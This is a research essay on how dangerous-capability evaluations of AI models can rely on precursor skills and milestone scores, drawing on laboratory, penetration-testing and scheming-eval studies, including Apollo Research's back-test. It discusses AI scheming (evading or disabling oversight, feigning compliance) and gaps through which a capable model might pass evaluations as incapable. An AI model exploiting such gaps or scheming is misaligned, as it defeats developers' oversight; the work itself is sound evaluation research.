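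A bolder experiment would forbid some of the professionals from using the precursor skill. If one of them completed the takeover anyway, the evaluators would have found a route that doesn't require the skill, without waiting for a model to find it. If none did, the result would be hard to interpret, because people do badly when forced to work in an unfamiliar way.

All of this evidence is about people. Suppose someone is 91% confident that an ordering holds for people. They think that if it does, there is a 60% chance it will also hold for the first AI model to succeed, and that if it doesn't, it won't hold for the model either. They should then be about 55% confident that it will hold for the model. Even a perfect study of human experts could not raise that above 60%.

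### How much data there is

Very few published results could fill in such a table for a threat-relevant task. A study would need to include people who can complete the full task, test them separately on the precursor, and let them attempt the full task even if they fail the precursor test. Two recent studies come close in different ways.

The larger study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants started with pipetting, then moved on to the core sequence of cell culture (keeping a line of human cells alive), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production. A final task measured RNA. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to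 have access to large language models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. Four people in the first group and five in the second completed the core sequence.

These nine people all succeeded at cell culture, as did 95 of the 153 participants overall. Applying the formula from the example of the 40 professionals would give a Bayes factor of about 73 in favour of cell culture being necessary. That factor would be worthless, because the rules of the trial guaranteed the ordering. Hong and colleagues counted cell culture as part of completing the sequence, and they let participants attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture.

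The pipetting task came closer to testing whether a precursor is necessary. At first, participants had to pass it before moving on. On the second day, after low success rates, the researchers lowered the standard for moving on, and participants who still had not met it by day 10 could proceed to cell culture and cloning anyway. If anyone completed the core sequence without ever passing the pipetting test, that would be evidence against passing it being a necessary precursor.

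Whether one skill must come before another can depend on what someone else provides. In the trial, the researchers supplied the DNA for the virus production task, so a participant could fail at cloning and still succeed at virus production. Outside the trial, someone has to make or obtain that DNA.

The trial also gives some evidence of how far to trust expert judgment about what a task requires. People had assumed that novices would find cell culture difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge, such as judging the health of cells by eye, which biologists traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet 55% of the participants with only the internet succeeded without one. On the core sequence, by contrast, participants did worse than predicted. Subject-matter experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% with the internet alone and 27% with language models, but the actual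 rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. These forecasts were about difficulty, not necessity, but an expert who overestimates a novice's need for a mentor could also overestimate an attacker's need for a skill.

The other study, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), tested experts. Ten security professionals looked for flaws in a university network of about 8,000 machines, and several AI agents were given the same job. The setting was unusually realistic, although the university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. But the study included no separate precursor tests, and all ten professionals found at least one critical flaw that gave high-level access to a system. Because none of them failed, finding that all ten had a particular precursor would be very little evidence that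 the task requires it. Lin and colleagues also say the sample was too small for statistical tests.

What the professionals did is informative all the same. All ten began by scanning the network. After that their approaches diverged, with some moving methodically through the stages of an attack and others jumping between opportunities. They found 49 distinct flaws between them. Two of these turned up in most people's reports, and most of the others in only one or two. The study therefore offers some support for a common first step and very little for a fixed sequence after it. (Expert trials like this can also yield completion times, which evaluators use as a measure of difficulty.)

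The results are less encouraging for the capture-the-flag suites in the template by Goemans and colleagues. Lin and colleagues ran GPT-5 in two agent frameworks, their own ARTEMIS and an existing one called CyAgent. On Cybench, a standard set of capture-the-flag challenges, the two versions solved 48.6% and 45.9%, a difference they attributed to chance. On the university network, the ARTEMIS version outscored half of the professionals, while the CyAgent version finished below every person and every other agent that reported a flaw. An evaluator who used Cybench as the proxy would have judged the two systems about equally dangerous.

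### When a model takes another route

Human experts often take similar courses, use the same tools and learn skills in the same order. If the usual course teaches exploit writing before network intrusion, nearly everyone who can break into a network will be able to write exploits, whether or not breaking in requires it. Evaluators could partly allow for this by looking for people who learned in some other way. But even self-taught professionals have human memory, patience and tool preferences, which an AI model may not share.

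Lin and colleagues found a small example. Six of the ten professionals found a flaw in a server with a modern web interface. None of them found the same flaw in an older server, because they gave up when their browsers wouldn't load the page over its outdated encryption. ARTEMIS, which used a command line and couldn't operate graphical interfaces, got into the older server easily.

An analyst who had watched only the professionals might well have listed "can operate a web interface" as a precursor for breaking into this kind of server. ARTEMIS lacked that ability and broke in anyway, so for this one small task the precursor belongs in the lower-right cell. The same inability did hinder ARTEMIS elsewhere on the network, where eight of the ten professionals used a graphical interface to reach a more serious flaw. ARTEMIS found that flaw only when the researchers gave it hints. The analyst could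 not have learned from the professionals' results alone that the precursor would be a good guide to ARTEMIS's performance on the second target but not the first.

Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) ask more generally whether abilities in AI models build on one another as they do in people. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* sorts 14 kinds of ability into three layers, based partly on the order in which people develop them and partly on which abilities seem to depend on which others. The researchers note that language models often show *ability inversion*, doing well on tasks that people consider advanced while making mistakes in counting and other elementary operations. They also state that their method "does not independently validate its proposed dependency relations". Ability inversion is a reason to doubt that the human order applies to models, but it doesn't prove otherwise,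 because a model that sometimes miscounts may still be able to count.

*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024) measured twelve abilities from different stages of child development in models that handle images as well as text. It found only weak correlations between abilities from different stages, which the researchers took as a sign that the models' later abilities do not depend on the earlier ones as they do in children. The finding is suggestive, but a weak correlation can't rule out necessity. If nearly every model has an early ability, scores on it will hardly vary, so they will correlate weakly with everything else even if every later ability requires it.

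Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) provide larger-scale evidence from computational science in *NatureBench*. They took 90 problems from papers in six journals of the *Nature* family, such as *Nature Methods*, hid the papers' methods, and had AI agents try to match the published results without searching the web. Of 900 attempts by ten agents, 32.2% matched the published result. The rate was 37.7% when the agent's method belonged to the same broad family as the paper's, and 29.6% when it belonged to a different family.

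These percentages imply that roughly two thirds of the attempts used a different family of methods from the scientists', and that those attempts produced about six in ten of the matches. The scientists' family of methods was therefore not required for most of the successes. The agents most often succeeded by turning the scientific problem into a standard machine learning problem, in which a program learns from labelled examples to predict an answer.

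A defender of task analysis can point out that the scientists' approach worked more often, by about eight percentage points, and that choosing the wrong method was the most common reason for failure. A better objection is that Wang and colleagues recorded which method an agent used, and an agent that used one method might have been able to use the other. Their results therefore count against the claim that a model must follow the human route, but are much weaker evidence about whether it must be able to follow it.

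It is also unclear how far the 29.6% would carry over to a cyberattack or a laboratory procedure. The agents in *NatureBench* had to reach a number, which can be done in many ways. Sometimes an agent could beat the published figure on one measure while ignoring the original method's other goals. Physical tasks may allow fewer alternatives. For example, a cell culture has to stay alive whichever method is used. The experiment is therefore a good reason to doubt that published human methods are requirements in general, but it gives no estimate of how often a threat task has an alternative route.

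Researchers writing about inability arguments have recognised this problem, mostly in connection with fine-tuning. Goemans and colleagues note that a model might fail to learn from demonstrations of a task but still succeed by a strategy the evaluators did not think of. Balesni and colleagues imagine a model that is poor at solving physics problems by deriving exact answers but good at solving them by writing simulations. Evaluators who trained it only on derivations would underestimate it. Similarly, evaluators who decided that deriving answers was a necessary precursor to some dangerous piece of engineering would clear a model that could do the engineering by simulation.

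### Widening the precursor

The natural reply is to define the precursor to cover every known route. The precursor could be the ability to get into the network by an exploit, a stored password or any other method that experts can name, rather than the ability to write an exploit. The model that logs in with a password is then no longer a counterexample.

Among the hundred imaginary models, 40 could not write the exploit, and two of those took over the network with a password. Suppose ten of the 40, including those two, can find and use a stored password. Under the wider definition, only 30 models fail the precursor, and none of them took over the network, so the ordering holds again. But the other eight of those ten still can't complete the takeover. They are harmless as far as this task goes, and their developers can no longer use the precursor to show it.

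Each route that the developer adds makes it harder to show that a model lacks the precursor. If a model has a 20% chance of passing the test for each of five routes, and the results are independent, it will fail all five only 33% of the time. Each route also needs its own test, and the model has to fail every test because it lacks the capability, not for some other reason. In the extreme case, the precursor becomes "can get into the network by some means". That is certainly necessary, but the only convincing test is to let the model try to get into the network, which is a large part of the threat task.

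A moderately wide precursor may still be useful, especially for models that are far from completing any known route. Gemini 2.0 Flash made simple syntax errors, and a developer could easily have shown that it failed at many routes. The approach gets harder as models improve, because a model only has to pass one of the tests to have the precursor.

Balesni and colleagues provide an example of a wide precursor that still leaves a gap. Their subject is *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. They consider a basic ability that they call scheming reasoning to be "a prerequisite for all harmful behaviors from scheming models". To have this ability, a model must be able to recognise that someone with opposing goals influences whether it can achieve its own. It must also be able to respond in at least one of three ways: playing along for now, evading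 or disabling the oversight, or trying to change the other party's goals.

Given how Balesni and colleagues define scheming, the claim is nearly true by definition. However, a developer's main worry is the harm, such as hidden vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure software, which can occur without scheming. They acknowledge that a malicious person could fine-tune a model to insert vulnerabilities even if the model could never have come up with the plan. The developer therefore needs further evidence, for example that nobody has tampered with the training data, that the model couldn't cause the harm even after such fine-tuning, or that safeguards would catch it.

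A precursor that covers every route experts can name will still miss any route they haven't thought of. Goemans and colleagues deal with this by leaving novel cyberattacks out of their task analysis. They would instead have the developer monitor how people use the system after release, revise the safety case when something new appears, and be ready to take the system offline. They say this could fail because the harm might arrive faster than the developer can respond, monitoring might miss what people do with copies of an openly released model, and a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw its product.

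## Using partial progress through the threat task

The four-cell table counts a model that breaks into a company's network and stops one step short of taking it over as failing the threat task, just like a model that never gets past the login page. Some evaluators think this discards much of the information they need. They score each attempt at *milestones*, intermediate points in a longer task, and use the scores to judge how close a model is to *end-to-end success*, which means completing the whole task from the start by any route.

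Milestone scores can distinguish between models that have the same completion rate. *MineExplorer* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on tasks in the video game Minecraft, where the agent has to work out some of the steps for itself. On tasks with four dependent steps, six models completed nothing but reached, on average, between 24% and 33% of the milestones. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, reaching 53% of the milestones and completing 12% of the tasks. The two scores can rank models differently. GPT-5.4 reached slightly more milestones than GPT-5.2 (44% against 42%) but completed fewer than half as many tasks, although both counts were small (about four against nine).

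### Multiplying the milestones

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to turn milestone scores into an estimate of end-to-end success. Evaluators divide the task into milestones in a fixed order. For each milestone, they start the agent from a *prepared state* in which all the earlier ones are already complete, run it several times, and record how often it reaches the next one. They then multiply the rates:

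P(whole task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance of reaching the second milestone given that the first is complete. The prepared state can come from a person's solution or from one of the model's successful runs.

The probability of success at each step must be conditional on success at the earlier steps. When Hong and colleagues planned their laboratory trial, they assumed that novices with only the internet would succeed at cell culture 53% of the time, at cloning 58.5% and at virus production 42%. Multiplying these gives 13.0%. But the researchers also assumed that people who succeeded at cell culture would be better than average at virus production, which raised their estimate for the whole sequence to 18.8%.

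The method makes low success rates much easier to measure. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of passing each of four milestones, which gives it a one in 10,000 chance of completing the task. In 100 full runs, evaluators would have a 99% chance of seeing no success. They would also learn little about the later milestones, because only about ten runs would get past the first. If they instead made 100 runs at each milestone, they would see about ten successes at each, and the product of the four measured success rates would have a typical error (one standard deviation) of about 64% of the true value. That estimate is imprecise, but it would take about 24,000 full runs to match it. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance of the product is never larger than that of the direct estimate when the number of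 samples at each milestone equals the number of full runs. The proof applies only if the milestones together make up the task.

Engineers use a closely related method, *subset simulation*, to estimate the chance that a tall building fails in an earthquake. Zuev (2015) calculates in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* that direct simulation would need a million runs to estimate a one in 10,000 chance of failure with a typical error of 10%, and each run requires a structural calculation that takes a lot of computing. Subset simulation instead multiplies the chances of passing a series of thresholds. For example, it might multiply the chance that the top of the building moves more than 20 centimetres by the chance that it moves more than 40, given that it moves more than 20, and so on up to the point of failure. The top cannot move a metre without first moving 20 centimetres,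 so every failure passes every threshold.

Nothing guarantees this for milestones in a cyberattack. A few tasks come close, because their designers fix the order. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and gives the model the strategy in its prompt. The correct position before each move is therefore known, so the researchers could estimate the success rate per move from a random sample of moves. In one of Phuong and colleagues' own tasks, setting up a Bitcoin wallet, the agent downloads wallet software, creates a wallet and generates an address. These steps also seem hard to reorder, though a model that could write a short script to generate the key and the address might not need the software.

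Multiplying the milestones' success rates cannot test the prerequisite ordering, because the multiplication is valid only if the ordering already holds. Højmark and colleagues explain that the method assumes an agent can solve the task only by completing every milestone in the planned order. If an agent always fails at the second milestone, the product is zero regardless of what else the agent might have tried, so the method repeats the inability argument with a milestone as the precursor.

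Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, set out what has to be true for results from prepared states to limit the risk in deployment. The agent must not skip a milestone, and there must be no alternative route. The agent's chance of passing a milestone in deployment, whatever has happened before, must also be no higher than its chance from the prepared state. They call this last condition the *transport assumption*, and they point out that the evaluation does not test it. It can fail if one circumstance helps at every step. Suppose a user's instructions are good enough in 10% of cases to get the agent through both milestones of a task, and that the agent otherwise always fails. Each milestone on its own has a 10% success rate and the product is 1%, but the true success rate is 10%. (The same conditions apply when every run at every milestone fails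 and evaluators use the milestones only to calculate an upper bound.)

An alternative route can cause an error of a similar size. Suppose an agent has a 50% success rate at each of four milestones, so the product is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The agent also has an independent 5% chance of completing the task by a route that bypasses the milestones. Its true success rate is 1 − (1 − 0.0625)(1 − 0.05), or about 10.9%. More runs at each milestone would only narrow the interval around 6.25%. The error grows as the milestones get harder. At 10% each, the product is 0.01% and the true rate is about 5%, or 500 times as high. If the agent always fails at one milestone, the product is zero but the true rate is still 5%.

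Full runs are a useful check. In a hundred runs, the chance of never seeing a route that occurs in 5% of runs is less than 1%, but for a route that occurs in 0.1% of runs, it is about 90%. Similarly, Zuev notes that engineers often use direct simulation to check faster methods.

Even when the ordering holds, the product is only the chance of one unbroken pass through the task. An attacker who has got into a network may be able to stay there and try the next step again. In the model that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use, an agent with a 10% chance of passing each of four milestones has at most a 0.37% chance of finishing within 40 milestone attempts if every failure sends it back to the start. If it keeps the milestones it has passed, its chance is 58%.

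### When only the final answer counts

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten multi-step tasks that models could sometimes complete, such as following a trail of puzzles through text files. GPT-4o attempted six of the tasks and GPT-3.5-turbo the other four. For each task, the researchers made 100 full runs and took 100 samples at each milestone, starting the later milestones from successful runs by the same model. They graded the full runs using both strict grading, which required the agent to submit the correct value at every milestone in order, and outcome-based grading, which depended only on the final answer.

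| Task | Milestone estimate (97.5% upper limit) | Full runs, strict grading | Full runs, final answer only | Successful runs that failed strict grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 95.2% (96.6%) | 96% | 96% | 0 of 96 |
| Food sales data | 76.9% (84.4%) | 73% | 95% | 22 of 95 |
| Freon volume | 55.6% (64.9%) | 58% | 91% | 33 of 91 |
| Scavenger hunt through files | 39.2% (47.7%) | 46% | 79% | 33 of 79 |
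| Collatz sequence | 66.6% (75.3%) | 72% | 76% | 4 of 76 |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 31.7% (39.8%) | 38% | 48% | 10 of 48 |
| Debugging a program | 36.4% (45.2%) | 30% | 40% | 10 of 40 |
| Fibonacci number | 24.8% (32.8%) | 27% | 29% | 2 of 29 |
| Marathon pace | 17.6% (23.2%) | 20% | 25% | 5 of 25 |
| Modifying a script twice | 0.1% (0.3%) | 1% | 3% | 2 of 3 |

With strict grading, which enforces the method's assumptions, the estimates were good. Only one task's success rate fell outside the 97.5% interval, and that task had a single success in 100 runs, which could easily have been luck. When grading counted only the final answer, seven of the ten success rates fell outside the interval, all above it.

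Both gradings apply to the same runs, so the model, the task and the luck are identical. The gap between the two gradings consists only of runs in which the agent got the right answer without passing every milestone as planned. There were 121 such runs among the 582 successes, or about one in five, and in those runs passing all the milestones was unnecessary.

The one-in-five figure is rough. It may be too high, because an agent could have completed the work for a milestone but submitted the result wrongly or not at all. It may also be too low for more open-ended tasks. Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which favoured the method, and their prompt told the agents to submit a value at each milestone, which probably kept them close to the planned route. The gap was also uneven across tasks, with three accounting for 88 of the 121 runs. Two of the seven misses (the Collatz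 sequence and marathon pace) were so narrow that sampling error could explain them.

These runs do not refute the prerequisite ordering either. GPT-4o passed every milestone of the scavenger hunt in 46 runs, so it had the abilities that the milestones tested, and the ordering requires only that a successful model have them. The runs do show that the success rate can exceed a milestone product. A developer who treated the 47.7% limit for the scavenger hunt as a worst case would have underestimated the success rate by more than 30 percentage points.

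GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo are old models, but newer work also shows that agents can have a high final success rate without reliable intermediate steps. *Prefix Executability* (2026) compared several designs for tool-using agents. On one set of tasks, ReAct, a common design, had a final success rate of 0.94 but scored only 0.47 on one of the paper's measures of reliability during the task.

Phuong and colleagues also had a fallback, *expert best-of-N*, for milestones that an agent could not pass. At each step, the model produces N possible continuations, and the evaluators sort them from most to least probable according to the model. An expert then picks the first one that seems to make progress. If that continuation is at position i, the evaluators multiply the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)), so an agent that needs more help gets a lower estimate.

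The flaw is that even the first position has a weight of only 1/2, so the estimated chance of success halves at every step even for an agent that needs no help. On the simplest task, doubling a number, the agent succeeded in 96% of full runs, but expert best-of-N estimated 0.4%, about what eight halvings produce. Højmark and colleagues found that the method underestimated success on all ten tasks and that its estimates correlated only weakly with the true rates. They credit it with needing no fixed milestones and with bringing out rare behaviour. However, the expert still has to recognise progress, and could pass over the first step of an unfamiliar route.

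### Novices who got part of the way

Step-level results were more useful in the laboratory trial, because the nine completions were too few and too evenly split between the two groups to show whether language models helped. Hong and colleagues had set one milestone for each task in advance, but the milestones came late in the procedures, so they could not distinguish people who had made a good start from people who had hardly begun.

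The researchers therefore divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and recorded how many participants completed each one. The group with language models was ahead at every step except the final step of molecular cloning. Using a statistical model of how far each participant got, the researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that access to language models helped people progress.

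Being ahead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a procedure has normally passed the first four. A group that is better only at getting started will therefore tend to stay ahead for several steps. The statistical model avoids this problem by using only the furthest step each person reached. But it assumes that access to language models improves the odds by the same factor at every point in a task, and the cloning results give some reason to doubt this. Participants with language models requested their first materials sooner than the others, but this lead had gone by the end of the task. They requested the correct materials at about the same rate as the others, because the language models often gave them wrong DNA sequences or reagents.

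The trial is good evidence that partial progress can reveal an effect when completions are too rare to show it. This matters for a developer making an inability argument, because a model's low completion rate can hide real help with the earlier steps. Evidence of that help does not establish whether any of those steps was necessary.

### Skipping a milestone or supplying it

Even before any model has completed the threat task, evaluators can test whether a milestone is necessary by blocking it and checking whether agents still reach a later one. Suppose the milestone is exploiting a flaw in a web server, and the later one is reading a file on an internal machine. The evaluators repair the flaw, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and run the agents again. If any agent reads the file, the exploit is not necessary for reaching the later milestone.

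The test can also give some support to a claim of necessity. Suppose agents read the file in 20 of 50 runs with the flaw in place and in none of 50 runs after the repair. Unlike the two groups of models that always failed, these agents succeed at clearly different rates with and without the flaw, which is good evidence that they rely on the exploit. The evaluators still can't conclude that the exploit is necessary for every agent, because the success rate without the flaw could be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, and a later model might find a route that these agents never tried.

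A successful skip also needs careful interpretation. An agent that can write exploits might get in by another route when the flaw is gone, but the ordering is about models that can't write them. Evaluators should therefore repeat the test with models that fail a separate exploit-writing test, and check that those failures are real. They should also check that the agent really skipped the milestone and that the scoring did not just miss it. Milestones are also hard to design. Ju and colleagues had a team of AI agents design the Minecraft tasks, and human reviewers accepted only 65.5% of those with four steps. To pass, a task needed a sound order of steps, a good scene and rules that detected each milestone correctly.

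The opposite test is to supply the milestone. Suppose a model that cannot write exploits never reads the internal file in 50 runs. The evaluators then give it a working exploit, and it reads the file in 20 of 50 runs. This shows that the model can complete the later steps and that the lack of an exploit held it back on this route. An exploit may still be unnecessary, because the model might have read the file just as often if the evaluators had supplied an administrator's password instead.

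Testing a model with a milestone supplied is still important for safety, because a user might also be able to supply it, much as the researchers in the laboratory trial supplied the DNA for virus production. Criminals can buy stolen passwords or write the exploit themselves. A model that cannot complete one step of an attack may be dangerous when used by someone who can supply that step, even if the attack requires it.

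Failure is more reassuring when it persists across milestones. Suppose a model fails at the second milestone, and also fails at the third and fourth when evaluators supply everything before them. A route that bypasses only the second milestone will not help it, because it would need a route around all three. Milestones best support an inability argument in this case. Evaluators still need to look for alternative routes, but their conclusion depends much less on any single precursor.

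An evaluator can also supply a plan. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) gives web-browsing agents a list of human-written subgoals and measures how many they complete. An agent that does well with the list and badly without it can carry out the actions but has trouble planning them. An evaluator who tested the agent only without the list might have concluded that it lacked both abilities.

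*Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that supplying some of a task's steps can reveal differences between models that fail the whole task. The researchers studied ten base models, which have not yet had the further training that turns a language model into an assistant or agent. Base models score close to zero on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, because they can't operate the tools. The researchers took successful attempts by stronger models and found the first step at which the software passed its tests. They then started each base model just before that step and gave it 16 tries. Ranking the base models by the share of problems they solved this way gave almost the same order as ranking their fully trained versions on the complete benchmark. The rank correlation was 0.988, the value for ten models when one adjacent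 pair is swapped.

Tests of coding skill outside the task were much less consistent. Their rank correlations with the same results ranged from 0.83 down to −0.39 for HumanEval, a test in which models write short functions. Precursor tests are usually separate exercises of this kind, so they may predict performance on a threat task less well than tests of the same skill within the task.

However, predicting a ranking does not establish necessity. Yu and colleagues did not ask whether a model that failed at the decisive step could have solved the problem differently from the start. Also, none of their base models could operate the tools reliably until further training gave them that ability. A developer who correctly judged that the base models lacked this precursor would have been wrong to assume the same of the versions people later used.

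Supplied steps can also give away more than evaluators intend. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) starts base models from the opening steps of another model's attempt. The researchers acknowledge that these steps may offer some guidance, for example by showing which files are relevant, and they checked that the steps did not reveal the solution. Evaluators who place an agent inside a network need a similar check, because a command history left on the machine could show the agent where to go next. A prepared state can also understate an agent's ability if the agent would have gathered useful information on its way there. One way to detect these effects is to use several prepared states, including some from the agent's own successful runs, and see whether the results change.

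Skip tests work for a milestone only when agents can reach a later one. If models can read the internal file but none has completed the attack, evaluators can test whether the exploit is necessary for reading the file, but not whether it is necessary for the final takeover. Testing that requires a comparable task that some model has already finished.

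## Testing the order on hard tasks that models have already passed

Gemini 2.0 Flash failed the hard capture-the-flag challenges, but eight months later Gemini 3 Pro had solved most of them. If someone had claimed after the first result that no model would solve these challenges without some easier skill, they could later have checked that claim against Gemini 3 Pro's success.

Models have passed many other tasks that every model used to fail. For those tasks, the entries in the right-hand column of the four-cell table are AI models rather than human experts. An evaluator can therefore take an *intermediate task*, one that is hard but less dangerous than the threat task, and check whether the models that passed it had the abilities that people would have called necessary beforehand. If evaluators repeatedly choose the right precursors for intermediate tasks, that is a reason to trust their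 choice for the threat task, but if they are repeatedly wrong, nobody should use the same method to rule out a cyberattack.

### Hiding the successes

A *hold-out test* hides the results on a task that models have already passed, predicts them from easier tasks, and then compares the prediction with what happened. To test a prerequisite claim in this way, evaluators would:

1. Choose a hard intermediate task that every model once failed and several have since passed.
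2. Hide the results of all the models that passed it, so that the remaining data look like the data for a threat task today.
3. Use the remaining results, and whatever they know about the task, to choose a precursor and the score below which a model counts as lacking it. They should write both down.
4. Uncover the hidden results and count the *misses*, which are models that passed the intermediate task but scored below the mark on the precursor.

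Suppose the intermediate task is to take over a practice network of five machines, and 12 models have done it. The evaluators set aside those models' scores on a set of exploit-writing exercises and study the models that failed the task. They then decide that a model needs to solve at least half of the exercises to take over the network. When they look at the 12 models' scores, they find that 11 solved more than half and one solved 30%. The claim has failed for this task, unless the model that solved 30% could write exploits and the exercises didn't show it.

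If the evaluators had seen the 12 scores first, they could have set the mark at 30% and reported no misses, because a mark can always be set low enough to fit the models used to choose it. Even if the next successful model resembles the first 12, it has a one in 13 chance (about 8%) of scoring below all of them. The chance is higher if newer models have different strengths.

It is better to also hide the results of every model released after the first success, including those that failed, because evaluators at the time could not have seen them. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) describes a way to do this repeatedly. The researchers sorted models by release date into four groups. They fitted a statistical model to the first group and predicted the second group's benchmark scores, then fitted one to the first two groups and predicted the third's, and so on. They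 were not testing for necessity, but the same splits would give three tests of a prerequisite claim instead of one.

Their results also show why a hold-out test needs a baseline to compare the precursor with, because general ability predicts a lot without any theory of what a task requires. A single number summarising a model's other benchmark scores predicted the hidden scores with a typical error of 0.068, where a perfect score is 1. When release date alone was the predictor, the error was 0.146.

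Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, found the same thing on a larger scale. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model explain over 90% of the variation on the benchmarks that models share. They then predicted the scores of 27 newly released models, using only data from before each model's release and five of its own scores, with a median error of 4.83 points. A precursor test that predicts success on the practice network may therefore just measure general ability, and five unrelated benchmarks might have predicted that success equally well.

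One way to check is to run the whole procedure on an ability that nobody thinks is necessary, such as writing limericks. If all 12 successful models can also write limericks, then finding no misses is very weak evidence that an ability is necessary. The strength of the evidence can be estimated by comparing models of equal general ability, as was done for the 40 professionals. If 90% of the models that failed the network but are about as capable can write exploits, the Bayes factor from 12 successes without a miss is only 3.5.

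A small median error is also much less than a developer needs. A method could predict most models' scores to within five points and still be badly wrong about one model, and a single exception is enough to disprove a prerequisite claim.

### What makes an intermediate task a fair stand-in

The reason for thinking that the threat task requires the precursor must also apply to the intermediate task. Suppose a developer claims that attackers need to write exploits because companies no longer leave passwords exposed. A practice network with passwords in its shared folders would be an unfair test of that claim, since a model could get in by a route that the developer says no longer exists in real networks. The opposite mistake is to build a practice network in which an exploit is the only way in. No model could then produce a counterexample, just as no participant in the laboratory trial could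 complete the core sequence without succeeding at cell culture.

Some of the models that might pass must lack the precursor. If they all have it, every model that passes will have it too, and the precursor will look necessary even if it isn't (trivial necessity). Evaluators should therefore use results from soon after a model first passes the task, and they need successes from several model families.

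*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that even a test of a narrow skill involve a realistic task, that the relation between the test's difficulty and the capability threshold be easy to understand, and that evaluators define strictly what they are testing. For example, "malicious code creation", writing malware, and writing code that gets past the three most common endpoint security products are different skills, and a model would get different results on each. Strict definitions matter for a hold-out test because it is hard to refute the claim that a vaguely defined precursor is necessary. If a model takes over the practice network after failing the exploit exercises, an evaluator who had named "offensive coding" as the precursor can still defend the claim by pointing to some other coding test that the model passed.

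The intermediate task should measure what a model can do, not what it is inclined to do. Evaluators should commit to a list of tasks in advance and publish all the results. Otherwise they may report only the results that suggest the precursor is necessary.

Few published studies meet even half of these conditions. The closest one for a safety-relevant target had discouraging results.

### Apollo Research's back-test

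In May 2024, Apollo Research built two suites of tests for precursors to scheming. One tested whether a model acting as an agent could reason about itself to complete a task, and the other tested whether it could keep track of what another person knew. Apollo used both in its assessment of GPT-4o. In December 2024, it released a suite for scheming itself, which gives a model a goal that conflicts with the wishes of its developers or users and records whether it responds with deception or subversion. Each task in all three suites has an easy, a medium and a hard version, and the easier versions give more hints.

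Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares the precursor suites with the target suite. Apollo ran 22 models on every evaluation, 100 times each. It had built the precursor suites seven months before the target suite came out, so it could not have designed them to fit the target suite's results.

Apollo first checked each suite separately and found that the hints mostly worked as intended. Between the easy and medium versions, 75.9% of comparisons in the precursor suite had the expected order, 8.3% had the reverse order, and the rest were ties. In the scheming suite, 55.3% had the expected order and 7.9% had the reverse. Ties were much more common between the medium and hard versions, because many models scored zero on both.

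Apollo then compared both kinds of test with a published index of general capability. The precursor scores had a statistically significant correlation of 0.816 with the index. The scheming scores' correlation of 0.412 was not significant, and with 22 models the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.7. These two figures suggest how weak the correlation between the precursor and scheming scores might be. If general capability were all that the two suites had in common, that correlation would be the product of the two figures, about 0.34, and the precursor scores would account for about 11% of the variation in the scheming scores. When Apollo predicted the scheming scores directly from the precursor scores, the precursor scores explained little of the variation.

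In the analysis most relevant to an inability argument, Apollo searched for a usable warning threshold. It wanted to be able to make claims such as "no model that scores below 0.3 on the precursors scores above 0.1 on scheming". At each level of difficulty, it tested ten precursor thresholds against ten scheming thresholds and counted the cases in which a model passed the scheming threshold without reaching the precursor threshold. It found such cases for many pairs in which the precursor threshold was at least as high as the scheming threshold.

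Some pairs had few misses, but Apollo described many of these claims as almost trivially true, such as one that set the scheming mark at 0.85. If hardly any model scores above that mark, few models could have been misses. An evaluator can create this same empty-column problem by setting the target mark high enough.

The precursors had a better chance in this test than they would in practice, because the search covered a hundred pairs with all the results in view. A developer has to choose one pair before any model passes the target. Apollo makes a similar point about its own predictions, which also used hindsight, and concludes that the reliability it found was clearly insufficient for high-stakes decisions.

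The easy versions of the precursor tasks were somewhat useful as predictors, while the hard versions were neutral or misleading. A precursor is supposed to be easier than its target. Models mostly scored higher on the precursors than on scheming at the easy and medium levels, but not at the hard level. Apollo explains that the hard precursor tasks often depended on one unusual insight. A model had to notice, without any hint, that something about its environment was not as it seemed. Even very capable models often failed to check and scored zero.

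A model that never thought to check may have been able to deal with the problem once it knew about it. The hard versions therefore measured whether a model happened to notice something, which isn't the ability anyone had claimed was necessary for scheming. This is awkward for developers, because their models are most likely to fail the hard version of a precursor, so that version would let them make an inability argument for longest.

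Apollo's main caveat is that the scheming suite mixes capability with *propensity*, meaning what a model is inclined to do. A model that could scheme but doesn't will score zero on the target. This could explain much of the weak correlation, as well as the models that scored well on the precursors and badly on scheming. It explains the misses less well, because a model that schemes in a test is evidently able to scheme.

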